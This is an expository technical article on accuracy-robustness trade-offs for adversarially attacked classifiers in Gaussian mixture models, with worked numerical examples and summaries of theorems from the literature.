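# Adversarial robustness trade-offs in Gaussian mixture models

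## The Gaussian mixture model and the adversary

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted the pixel values of a photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, put the result in a different class. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to classify inputs correctly despite such changes. Networks trained for robustness often become less accurate on unaltered inputs, and much of the theory concerns whether that loss is avoidable.

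The Gaussian mixture model is about the simplest setting in which adversarial robustness can be calculated directly. This can't be done for photographs, because nobody can write down the distribution they follow. The model consists of two bell-shaped clouds of points, one per class, with a flat boundary between them. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) brought it into the study of adversarial examples. Even in this simple model, a classifier can be right on nearly every ordinary input and wrong on nearly every slightly altered one.

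### The data, the classifier and two kinds of error

Each data point has a label y, which is +1 or -1 with equal probability, and an input x, which is a list of d numbers. Inputs of the positive class scatter around a point μ and inputs of the negative class around -μ. The scatter is Gaussian, with the same covariance matrix Σ in both classes (Σ records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together). In symbols:

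x given y ~ N(yμ, Σ)

In the plainest version the coordinates vary independently, all with standard deviation σ, and Σ = σ²I.

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of x by a weight, adds the products to get a score ⟨w,x⟩, and predicts +1 if the score is positive and -1 if it is negative. Multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change any prediction, so the predictions depend only on the direction of w. Without an adversary, using only linear classifiers doesn't reduce the best achievable accuracy, because the most accurate classifier for this distribution is linear (Fisher's linear discriminant).

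Standard error is the probability of a wrong prediction on a fresh, unaltered input:

standard error = P( sign⟨w,x⟩ ≠ y )

For robust error, an adversary who knows the weights and the label may add a perturbation δ to the input first. The only restriction is a budget ε on the size of δ. One successful perturbation is enough, so an input counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every perturbation within the budget:

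robust error = P( some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives sign⟨w,x+δ⟩ ≠ y )

Standard and robust accuracy are one minus these.

The size of δ depends on the norm used to measure it. An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets every coordinate change by up to ε at once, while an ℓ2 budget of ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A change of ε in each of 10,000 coordinates is within the ℓ∞ budget, but its Euclidean length is 100ε, which is 100 times the ℓ2 budget.

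### How far an attack can move a linear score

After the attack, an input x of the positive class has score ⟨w,x⟩ + ⟨w,δ⟩, and the adversary chooses δ to make the second term as negative as possible. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the adversary can choose each coordinate of δ separately. The product w_j δ_j is at least -ε|w_j|, with equality when δ_j has size ε and the opposite sign to w_j, so the score falls by ε(|w_1| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁. Under an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best choice is δ = -εw/‖w‖₂, which points directly opposite to w and lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no allowed perturbation lowers it further. For the negative class, the signs reverse.

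Other norms work the same way. For an ℓp budget, Hölder's inequality gives a fall of ε‖w‖_q with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm that appears on the weights is the dual norm, so in general:

worst case of y⟨w,x+δ⟩ = y⟨w,x⟩ - ε‖w‖_dual

Against a linear classifier, the worst δ depends on the weights and the label but not on x. The adversary therefore shifts every input in a class by the same vector, which moves the whole Gaussian towards the decision boundary without changing its shape.

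Both accuracies follow in a line or two. The quantity y⟨w,x⟩ is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, hence Gaussian itself, with mean ⟨μ,w⟩ and standard deviation ‖Σ^(1/2) w‖. The classifier is right when this quantity is above zero, and right under attack when it is above ε‖w‖_dual. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. Then:

standard accuracy = Φ( ⟨μ,w⟩ / ‖Σ^(1/2) w‖ )

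robust accuracy = Φ( (⟨μ,w⟩ - ε‖w‖_dual) / ‖Σ^(1/2) w‖ )

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, state the two formulas as a lemma, and most of the theory of the model builds on it. The attack subtracts one term inside Φ. When Σ = σ²I, an ℓ2 attack subtracts ε/σ whatever the weights are. An ℓ∞ attack subtracts between ε/σ, if a single coordinate carries all the weight, and ε√d/σ, if all coordinates carry equal weight.

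The same step simplifies adversarial training. Ordinary training picks the weights that minimise an average loss over n examples, where the loss L is a decreasing function of y⟨w,x⟩, such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(-t)). Adversarial training does this after moving each training input to its worst position within the budget:

minimise over w: (1/n) Σ_i max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of L( y_i⟨w, x_i+δ_i⟩ )

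For a neural network the inner maximum requires a search at every step, and the search is only approximate. For a linear classifier the answer is already in hand, and the problem becomes:

minimise over w: (1/n) Σ_i L( y_i⟨w,x_i⟩ - ε‖w‖_dual )

Goodfellow and colleagues derived the logistic case and noted that it resembles adding a penalty on ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Here, though, the penalty is inside the loss, so it can fade once the classifier gets the training examples right by a wide margin.

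Researchers chose the model largely because its formulas are this short. Schmidt and colleagues also chose it because their main result is a proof of difficulty, and any difficulty that arises with two Gaussian clouds carries over to richer distributions that can reproduce them. A method that works on two clouds, however, may fail on photographs. The model is still in use. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) uses it to predict how the error evolves during adversarial training.

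There is also some evidence that the Gaussian mixture model resembles real data. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, fit a Gaussian mixture to the internal features that a pretrained network computes from an image. They prove that their robustness guarantee weakens gradually as the fit gets worse, and report guaranteed accuracies that match or beat earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled images. However, this evidence concerns the network's features, not raw pixels.

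### Ten thousand weak coordinates

Let d = 10,000, let every coordinate of μ equal 0.03, and let the noise be independent across coordinates with σ = 1. A classifier that uses a single coordinate is right only 51.2% of the time. If a classifier instead gives every coordinate weight 1, its average score for the positive class is 10,000 × 0.03 = 300. The standard deviation of the score is only √10,000 = 100, because independent errors partly cancel when they add. The average is therefore three standard deviations above zero, and standard accuracy is Φ(3), or 99.87%.

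An ℓ∞ adversary lowers each coordinate by ε and the score by 10,000ε.

| ℓ∞ budget ε | Average score after the attack, positive class | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 99.87% |
| 0.01 | 200 | 97.72% |
| 0.02 | 100 | 84.13% |
| 0.03 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.06 | -300 | 0.13% |

A change of 0.03 is 3% of the noise in a coordinate, too small to notice there. The attack does damage because 10,000 such changes all push the classifier's score in the same direction. The signal also adds up across coordinates, so signal and attack both grow in proportion to d, while the noise grows only as √d. The classifier reaches 99.87% accuracy by summing thousands of weak signals, and the adversary counteracts each of them.

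Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If each coordinate moves up or down by 0.03 with equal probability, the score typically moves by 3, compared with 300 when the adversary chooses the directions, and accuracy drops by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. An ℓ2 adversary with ε = 0.03 does only slightly more damage. It lowers the score by 3, which leaves robust accuracy at 99.85%, and it would need ε = 3 to reduce accuracy to 50%.

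The adding-up argument goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, who checked it on a linear classifier, a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, raised the error to 99%.

*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples arise because the boundary lies close to the data, not because the dimension is high. In the Gaussian model, this disagreement seems to be mostly about norms. The Euclidean distance from μ to the boundary is ⟨μ,w⟩/‖w‖₂ = 3, and the ℓ∞ distance is ⟨μ,w⟩/‖w‖₁ = 0.03. If the same separation is spread over more coordinates, the Euclidean distance stays at 3 while the ℓ∞ distance shrinks as 3/√d. High dimension alone does not reduce robustness, because if each coordinate's mean stays at 0.03, adding coordinates raises robust accuracy at ε = 0.01, which equals Φ(0.02√d).

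In the last row of the table, the shift of 0.06 in every coordinate is a shift by 2μ, which turns one cloud exactly into the other. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi set the budget in proportion to the size of μ for this reason. An input altered this much is indistinguishable from a genuine member of the other class, so it is debatable whether the classifier has made a mistake. Robust error is defined using the original label, so it counts this as a mistake. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, mention a stricter convention, under which an altered input counts only if its true label has not changed.

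### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The 50% and the 0.13% in the table have different causes. At ε = 0.03 the adversary can move both clouds onto the same spot, so no classifier can tell them apart. At ε = 0.06 a classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 still scores 50%, so the 0.13% results from the equal weights. Some robustness claims in this literature likewise apply to every classifier and others only to particular ones, and people often confuse the two.

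Some results describe limits set by the distribution, which hold even for someone who knows μ and Σ exactly and has unlimited computing power. The distribution may cap robust accuracy, or the weights that give the best standard accuracy may differ from those that give the best robust accuracy. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, call a trade-off of this kind fundamental, though they study the related problem of predicting a number instead of a class.

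*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives an example of how much the lowest possible robust error depends on the distribution. Two mixtures have noise with standard deviation 1 and a mean of length 6, so the best standard accuracy is the same in both. One spreads the mean evenly, with 6/√d in each coordinate, and the other puts all of it into a single coordinate. Against an ℓ∞ budget of 6/√d, the lowest possible robust error is 1/2 for the spread-out mean and, with d = 10,000, about one in a billion for the concentrated mean.

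The number of samples also limits robust accuracy when a good robust classifier exists but n examples are too few to find it. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, the best possible robust accuracy at ε = 0.01 is 97.72%. A learner who does not know μ can multiply each training input by its label and use the average as weights. By the formulas above, 100 examples give a standard accuracy of about 81% and a robust accuracy of about 53%, while 10,000 examples give 99.8% and 97.1%. Another learning algorithm might do better with the same data, so showing that the sample size is the cause requires a bound that holds for every algorithm. Schmidt and colleagues prove such a bound for their version of the model.

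Claims about one training procedure are narrower. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi compute exactly what adversarial training achieves at a given ratio α = n/d, in the limit where n and d are both large. They leave open what the best possible method would achieve at that ratio, so a poor result may be due to adversarial training rather than the data. With more data, the trade-off that adversarial training achieves can approach the fundamental one, as it does in the regression problem of Javanmard and colleagues when n/d grows.

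Bubeck and colleagues suggest that computation may also be an obstacle to robustness. Even if a robust classifier exists and the data suffice to identify it, there might be no feasible algorithm for finding it. This is mostly not a problem for the Gaussian mixture, since Dan and colleagues give an efficient method whose robust error is close to the best that any method can guarantee from n examples.

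Any of these kinds of limit can make a robustly trained classifier do worse on clean inputs, and adding data is one way to tell them apart. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) reports that on CIFAR-10 the gap in standard error between adversarial and ordinary training narrows as the training set grows, which is evidence against a limit set by the distribution. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a contrasting result for simplified transformer networks that classify new points from labelled examples of a Gaussian mixture. Adversarial training can lower their standard accuracy by a fixed amount even when the data are unlimited, so a shortage of samples cannot explain the loss.

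## The best robust classifier when the distribution is known

When μ, Σ and ε are known exactly, only the distribution limits how well a classifier can do. If the classifier with the lowest standard error (the Bayes-optimal classifier) also has the lowest robust error, accuracy and robustness don't conflict. Robust error will still be higher than standard error, because attacked inputs are harder to classify. If different classifiers minimize the two errors, lowering robust error below that of the Bayes-optimal classifier unavoidably means more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

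### The shift argument

Robust error involves a separate worst-case search for every input, so it is hard to minimise over all classifiers directly. It is easier to start with an adversary whose strategy is deliberately simple. This adversary picks one vector z within the budget, subtracts it from every positive input and adds it to every negative input. The classifier then faces a Gaussian mixture with means ±(μ - z) and the same covariance, and it can't make fewer mistakes than that mixture's own Bayes-optimal classifier. An adversary who tailors the perturbation to each input does at least as much damage. So for every classifier, linear or not, and every z within the budget, with equally common classes:

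robust error ≥ 1 - Φ( ‖Σ^(-1/2)(μ - z)‖ )

The length inside Φ is the distance from the shifted mean to the origin, in units of the noise. The bound is strongest at z*, the z that minimizes this distance.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that a linear classifier attains the bound. Its weights are the Bayes-optimal weights for the shifted mixture:

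w* = Σ^(-1)(μ - z*)

Since z* is the allowed point closest to μ, a small step from z* towards any other allowed z can't reduce the distance, which means that ⟨z,w*⟩ ≤ ⟨z*,w*⟩ for every allowed z. So z* is also the perturbation that lowers the score of w* the most, and ⟨z*,w*⟩ = ε‖w*‖_dual. The numerator in the formula for robust accuracy, ⟨μ,w*⟩ - ε‖w*‖_dual, therefore equals ⟨μ - z*,w*⟩, which is the squared length ‖Σ^(-1/2)(μ - z*)‖². The denominator is the same length without the square. Robust accuracy is then Φ of that length, which equals the bound, so an adversary who commits to a single shift before seeing the classifier does as well as one who chooses the shift afterwards.

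The result holds for any closed, convex set of perturbations that is symmetric about the origin, which includes every ℓp budget with p ≥ 1. Bhagoji and colleagues derived it using optimal transport, the theory of finding the best match between two distributions. If the adversary can move an input from each class to the same point, any classifier gets at most one of the two right. The unavoidable error therefore rises with the share of the two classes that can be paired this way. For almost any two equally common classes, the pairing that covers the largest share gives the lowest robust error exactly. For two Gaussians, shifting by z* produces that pairing.

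Dan and colleagues turned the remaining distance into a measure of difficulty, the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio:

AdvSNR = 2‖Σ^(-1/2)(μ - z*)‖

lowest robust error = 1 - Φ(AdvSNR/2)

This is the distance between the two class means, in units of noise, after the adversary has moved them as close together as the budget allows. The factor of 2 comes from the means sitting on opposite sides of the origin. When ε = 0, it is the classical signal-to-noise ratio. For 10,000 coordinates, each with mean 0.03 and noise 1, the ratio is 6 without an attack, 4 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, and 0 at 0.03. Dan and colleagues also use this ratio to express how fast a learner can approach the lowest robust error as it gets more data.

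### Attacks and noise of the same shape

With balanced classes, noise covariance σ²I and an ℓ2 attack, the allowed point closest to μ is z* = εμ/‖μ‖₂. Subtracting it shortens μ without changing its direction, so for every budget ε below ‖μ‖₂, the optimal weights point along μ and the Bayes-optimal classifier is also the optimal robust classifier. Its robust accuracy is Φ((‖μ‖₂ - ε)/σ), which falls as the budget grows.

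Bhagoji and colleagues found the same whenever the budget has the same shape as the noise, so the adversary can move inputs further in directions where the data vary more. When the shapes differ, the best attack generally isn't proportional to μ, and the best classifier changes with the budget.

An ℓ2 attack on coordinates with unequal noise is enough to produce a conflict. Substituting z* = εw/‖w‖₂ into the formula for the weights gives

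w = (Σ + λI)^(-1) μ, with λ = ε/‖w‖₂

so the optimal robust classifier treats each coordinate as if it had extra variance λ. This matters most for coordinates with very little noise. Suppose one coordinate has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.04. The Bayes-optimal classifier relies heavily on the quiet second coordinate and is right 99.9% of the time, but an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 cuts its accuracy to 24%. The optimal robust classifier for that budget gives the second coordinate much less weight and scores 98.0% on clean inputs and 96.6% under attack.

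### Unequal classes move the threshold

If one class is more common than the other, a conflict appears even with isotropic noise and ℓ2 attacks. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, worked out this case. Let π be the share of the positive class, let q = ln((1 - π)/π), and take σ = 1. The optimal robust classifier predicts +1 when

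⟨μ,x⟩ (1 - ε/‖μ‖₂) > q/2

The best robust classifier still uses the direction μ, but its threshold on ⟨μ,x⟩ is larger than the Bayes-optimal q/2 by a factor of 1/(1 - ε/‖μ‖₂). The attack moves the two classes closer together, which makes the input less informative. The class proportions therefore matter more, and the classifier favours the more common class more strongly.

The shift argument would also give this rule, because it doesn't depend on equal shares. Dobriban and colleagues instead used Gaussian isoperimetry, which says that among all regions containing a given share of a Gaussian, a half-space gains the least probability when extended by ε in every direction. For any classifier, positive inputs inside the region where it answers -1 are ordinary errors, and positive inputs within ε of that region are errors under attack. Replacing the region with a half-space that has the same probability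 under the positive class produces equally many ordinary errors and no more errors under attack. The same replacement works for the region where the classifier answers +1. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best test between two distributions, then shows that the two half-spaces leave no gap between them, and trimming any overlap only removes errors.

Unlike the shift argument, this proof shows that for any classifier, including a deep network, some threshold on ⟨μ,x⟩ does at least as well on both standard and robust error. Varying the threshold therefore gives every optimal trade-off between the two errors.

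Dobriban and colleagues plot these compromises for a mean of length 1, a positive share of 0.2 and ε = 0.5. In one dimension, with means ±1 and noise 1, the formulas give:

| Rule | Standard error | Robust error | Positive inputs classified correctly, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.69 (Bayes-optimal) | 11.2% | 20.8% | 62% |
| Threshold 1.00 | 11.8% | 19.2% | 50% |
| Threshold 1.39 (optimal robust) | 13.7% | 18.6% | 35% |
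| Always answer -1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0% |

Under attack, the Bayes-optimal classifier does worse than a rule that ignores its input. Moving the threshold to 1.00 raises standard error by 0.6 percentage points and lowers robust error by 1.6 points. Moving it the rest of the way raises standard error by another 1.9 points and lowers robust error by only 0.6. Most of the added error falls on the rare class, which matters if that is the class worth detecting.

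Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, found an odd consequence. Imbalance normally makes classification easier, because guessing the common class is right more often. For the optimal robust classifier, a moderate imbalance can raise standard error instead. When all coordinates have means of the same size and independent noise, this happens once the ℓ∞ budget exceeds half that size. With means ±1, noise 1 and ε = 0.7, the standard errors are:

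| Share of the positive class | Bayes-optimal classifier | Optimal robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 40% | 15.4% | 17.7% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 20.4% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 18.1% |

With a budget this large, even a modest imbalance pushes the threshold far into the rarer class. As the imbalance grows, the error eventually falls again because fewer inputs come from the rarer class.

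### Soft-thresholding under ℓ∞ attacks

An ℓ∞ attack can change the direction of the weights as well. With noise σ²I, the distance from μ to z is a sum over coordinates, and the adversary can minimise each term separately. If |μ_j| is at most ε, the adversary sets z_j = μ_j and erases that coordinate's signal completely. Otherwise the adversary moves the mean towards zero by ε. What remains is the soft-thresholded mean:

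w_j = sign(μ_j) · max(|μ_j| - ε, 0)

Bhagoji and colleagues gave this solution for balanced classes, and Dobriban and colleagues extended it to unequal classes, considering only linear classifiers. A coordinate with a mean below ε helps classify clean inputs, but the optimal robust classifier gives it no weight. It is a non-robust feature, a property that predicts the label but can be reversed by a perturbation within the budget. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute such features to the mismatch between the shapes of the budget and the noise.

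Suppose one coordinate has mean 2, another 10,000 coordinates each have mean 0.05, and all have noise with standard deviation 1. The Bayes-optimal classifier uses every coordinate and makes about four mistakes per 100 million clean inputs. A well-known construction by Tsipras and colleagues follows a similar pattern.

| ℓ∞ budget ε | Bayes-optimal classifier, robust accuracy | Optimal robust classifier, standard accuracy | Optimal robust classifier, robust accuracy |
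|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.98% | over 99.99% | 99.98% |
| 0.04 | 95.1% | over 99.99% | 98.6% |
| 0.05 | 76.5% | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| 0.06 | 41.8% | 97.7% | 97.4% |

At ε = 0.04, the optimal robust classifier gives each weak coordinate a weight of 0.01 and the strong one a weight of 1.96. There are ten thousand weak coordinates, so these small weights are enough to keep standard accuracy almost perfect. At ε = 0.05, every weak coordinate gets zero weight and the classifier uses only the strong one, which limits its standard accuracy to Φ(2) = 97.7%.

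So the conflict barely shows at small budgets. It then appears abruptly because all the weak coordinates have the same mean. If their means varied, they would drop out one after another.

### How much accuracy the conflict costs

For balanced classes and ℓ∞ attacks, Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show exactly when the Bayes-optimal classifier is also the optimal robust one. If the coordinates vary independently, the condition is that all nonzero means have the same size, which must be at least ε. The example with 10,000 coordinates of mean 0.03 meets this condition at every budget in the table up to 0.03, so its equal-weight classifier was already the best possible at those budgets. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues consider such symmetry unimaginable in practice, so the two classifiers normally differ.

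They also show that the conflict is mild at small budgets. Switching to the optimal robust classifier lowers standard accuracy by at most order ε², and by exactly that order when the coordinates vary independently with means of at least ε. This rate is expected because the Bayes-optimal classifier maximizes standard accuracy. Accuracy is flat near its maximum, so turning the weights by order ε changes it only by order ε².

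Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues conclude that robust classifiers with near-perfect accuracy are possible in theory for suitably small ε. In the example with one strong and 10,000 weak coordinates, their bound applies only up to an ε of about 0.029, where the loss of accuracy is negligible. It doesn't cover ε = 0.05, where standard accuracy drops by 2.3 percentage points.

Correlated noise can make the loss of standard accuracy much larger. Suppose two coordinates each have noise of variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them, and μ = (1, 0). The second coordinate carries no signal of its own, but it predicts most of the noise in the first, so the Bayes-optimal classifier subtracts 0.9 times the second from the first. This raises standard accuracy to 98.9%, from the 84.1% achievable with the first coordinate alone. An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.5 can push the two coordinates in opposite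 directions, which reduces this classifier's accuracy to 54.6%. The optimal robust classifier for that budget ignores the second coordinate and scores 84.1% on clean inputs and 69.1% under attack. Its standard accuracy is almost 15 points below that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, even with only two coordinates and unlimited data.

### Three classes and sudden jumps

In all the two-class examples, the weights and threshold change continuously with the budget ε, as long as ε is too small to erase the signal entirely. With three classes, the optimal robust classifier can change discontinuously. Dobriban and colleagues studied three Gaussian classes whose means lie on a line, using classifiers that assign a central interval to the middle class.

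If this interval is narrower than 2ε, the adversary can push every input out of it, so the classifier is never correct on inputs from the middle class under attack. It loses nothing by dropping the middle class and assigning the interval to the neighbouring classes. The best interval is therefore either empty or wider than 2ε.

For means -1, 0 and 1, noise 1, ε = 0.4 and equally common outer classes, their formulas put the switch at the point where the middle class makes up about 42% of the data. Just below that share, the optimal robust classifier never predicts the middle class, but just above it, the classifier predicts the middle class everywhere between -2.34 and 2.34, which covers most of the data. Both rules have a robust error of about 58% at the switch, so the robust error doesn't jump. Without an attack, the optimal classifier starts predicting the middle class at a share of about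 23%, and the interval where it does so widens gradually as the share grows.

These rules are optimal among classifiers that split the line into intervals in this way. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that no other classifier does better, and have proved it when the middle class is rare enough. The shift argument doesn't prove the conjecture in general, because the adversary pushes some middle inputs left and others right, and no single shift does both. When the classes are equally common and ε = 0.3, the argument gives a lower bound on robust error of at most about 49%, while the best interval rule has a robust error of about 56%.

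### Data with few underlying dimensions

Real data often vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, cite estimates of about 14 underlying dimensions for MNIST's 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and about 35 for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values each. They argue that this structure reduces the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy.

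In one model, a Gaussian mixture generates a hidden point u with k coordinates, means ±μ and variance 1 in each coordinate. A d × k matrix W maps u to a longer vector with d entries, and an increasing function φ is applied to each entry to give the observed input x = φ(Wu). The adversary alters x, not u. The Bayes-optimal classifier recovers u from x and then applies the usual linear rule.

What matters is how far an attack on x can move the recovered u. If σ_min(W) is the smallest factor by which W stretches any hidden direction, a perturbation of Euclidean length r moves u by at most a constant times r/σ_min(W). An ℓp budget of ε, with p ≥ 2, allows a Euclidean length of up to ε d^(1/2-1/p). Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that if

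ε d^(1/2-1/p) / σ_min(W) → 0

as d grows, the Bayes-optimal classifier's robust error approaches its standard error. Since no classifier has a lower standard error, it is then nearly optimal on both measures. They also construct a classifier whose two errors stay apart under the same conditions, so the structure makes a good robust classifier possible without making every classifier robust.

The condition is easy to meet for ℓ2 attacks. If each hidden coordinate is copied into many pixels, σ_min(W) grows with the number of copies while the attack budget stays fixed. The condition is much harder to meet for ℓ∞ attacks, because σ_min(W) has to grow faster than ε√d. When the entries of W have bounded size, σ_min(W) can't grow faster than √d, so the condition holds only if ε shrinks to zero. In both cases the theorem describes attacks that become negligible compared with the distance between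 the classes, which seems less reassuring than "low-dimensional structure removes the trade-off" might suggest.

Javanmard and Mehrabi also fitted low-dimensional Gaussian models to MNIST and generated images from them. The gap between the two errors vanished as the number of pixels grew relative to the number of underlying dimensions. This supports the theory for data that follow the fitted model exactly, but real digits follow it only approximately.

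### Changing a few coordinates without limit

An ℓ0 budget of k lets the adversary replace any k coordinates with arbitrary values. This set of perturbations isn't convex, so the theorem that a linear classifier is optimal doesn't apply. The adversary can flip any linear classifier's prediction by moving a single coordinate with a nonzero weight far enough, so robust accuracy is 0%, compared with 50% for always predicting the same class.

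A classifier that limits the influence of each coordinate can remain accurate when an adversary alters some of them. In the earlier example, with 10,000 coordinates of mean 0.03 and noise 1, classifying by the majority sign of the coordinates is correct on 99.2% of clean inputs, slightly below the linear rule's 99.87%. Each altered coordinate changes the difference between the numbers of positive and negative signs by at most 2, so robust accuracy is about 98.6% when the adversary may alter 10 coordinates, 91.8% for 50 and 65% for 100.

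No classifier can do much better than this as the adversary's budget grows. The two distributions of a single coordinate overlap so much that a positive and a negative input can be drawn together to agree in each coordinate with probability 97.6%. The pair then differs in about 239 of the 10,000 coordinates. An adversary who may alter 140 coordinates can almost always turn both inputs into the same point by changing half of the differing coordinates in each. By the pairing argument, every classifier's accuracy then falls to about 50%. The strongest ℓ0 attacks choose which coordinates to alter based on the input. Shifting the same 140 coordinates in every input would do almost nothing, because the other 9,860 would keep their full signal.

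How easy a distribution is to defend also depends on the attack. In the pair of mixtures from Dan and colleagues, the one whose mean is concentrated in a single coordinate is easier to defend against ℓ∞ attacks. The one with the spread-out mean is easier to defend against ℓ0 attacks, because altering one coordinate erases the concentrated mean but barely affects the spread-out one.

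## A conflict built from many weak features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known example of one strong coordinate and thousands of weak ones in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They chose a strong coordinate simple enough that they could bound every classifier's robust accuracy in terms of its standard accuracy.

The label y is +1 or -1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 coordinates, which are independent once the label is fixed:

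x_1 = y with probability p, and -y otherwise

x_2, …, x_(d+1) ~ N(ηy, 1)

The strong coordinate x_1 matches the label for a fraction p of inputs, and Tsipras and colleagues use p = 0.95 as their example. Each weak coordinate has a small mean η, of order 1/√d, and by itself predicts the label barely better than chance.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the weak coordinates are the mixture from the earlier ten-thousand-coordinate example. Because signal adds up faster than noise, the sign of their sum matches the label with probability Φ(η√d), which is 99.87% when η = 3/√d. An ℓ∞ budget of 2η lets the adversary shift every weak coordinate from N(ηy, 1) to N(-ηy, 1), so the sign of the sum is then wrong with the same probability. In the example, the strong coordinate moves from 1 to 0.94 at worst and keeps its sign.

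The Bayes-optimal classifier uses both sources of evidence. It predicts the sign of 2η(x_2 + … + x_(d+1)) + x_1 ln(p/(1 - p)). For p = 0.95, η = 0.03 and d = 10,000, the accuracies are:

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = η | Robust accuracy, ε = 2η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weak coordinates | 99.87% | 50% | 0.13% |
| Bayes-optimal | 99.95% | 66% | 0.5% |
| Strong coordinate only | 95% | 95% | 95% |

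### Why every accurate classifier is fragile

No classifier, linear or nonlinear, can score well in both columns of the table when the budget is 2η or more. The table alone does not establish this, but Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues does.

Take any classifier with standard error s. Let a be its error rate on clean inputs whose strong coordinate agrees with the label, and b its error rate on clean inputs whose strong coordinate disagrees. Then

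s = p·a + (1 - p)·b

Now let the adversary subtract 2ηy from every weak coordinate and leave the strong one alone. Consider an input with label +1 and x_1 = +1. After the attack, its weak coordinates follow the distribution for label -1, so it looks exactly like a clean input with label -1 whose strong coordinate disagrees. The answer +1 is correct for the attacked input and wrong for the clean one. The same holds with the signs reversed. Averaged over the two labels, the classifier is therefore right on attacked inputs of the agreeing kind exactly as often as it is wrong on clean inputs of the disagreeing kind, which is b. By the same reasoning, it is right on attacked inputs of the disagreeing kind with probability a. A better attack may exist, so

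robust accuracy ≤ p·b + (1 - p)·a

The term p·b equals p/(1 - p) times (1 - p)·b. Since p is at least 1/2, (1 - p)² is at most p², so (1 - p)·a is at most p/(1 - p) times p·a. Adding the two gives

robust accuracy ≤ s·p/(1 - p)

For p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the bound is 95%, which a classifier using only the strong coordinate attains. No classifier can have robust accuracy above p at this budget, because robust accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, which is below p when the standard error s is above 1 - p. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) presents the model with p = 0.9, where the multiplier is 9 and a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 9% robust accuracy.

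Textbooks tend to state the result more starkly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an informal theorem that every robust classifier must ignore the weak features. The actual bound limits robust accuracy more tightly as standard accuracy rises, and a classifier can get close to the limit at any point along this trade-off. For example, a classifier that uses the strong coordinate on a random 20% of inputs and the weak sum on the rest has a standard accuracy of 98.9% and a robust accuracy of 19.1%, where the bound is 21%.

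Switching from the Bayes-optimal classifier to the strong feature alone lowers standard accuracy by about 5 points and raises robust accuracy by more than 94 points. The loss of standard accuracy can never exceed 1 - p, so in this model it can be large only if the strong feature is often wrong.

### What ordinary and adversarial training choose

Although a robust classifier with 95% accuracy exists, ordinary training can fail to find it even with unlimited data. Theorem 2.2 of Tsipras and colleagues shows this for a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises the average hinge loss, max(0, 1 - y⟨w,x⟩), plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖₂². The theorem assumes that η is at least 4/√d, p is at most 0.975, and λ is chosen so that the best weights have length 1. Ordinary training then gives a standard accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1% at budgets of 2η or more.

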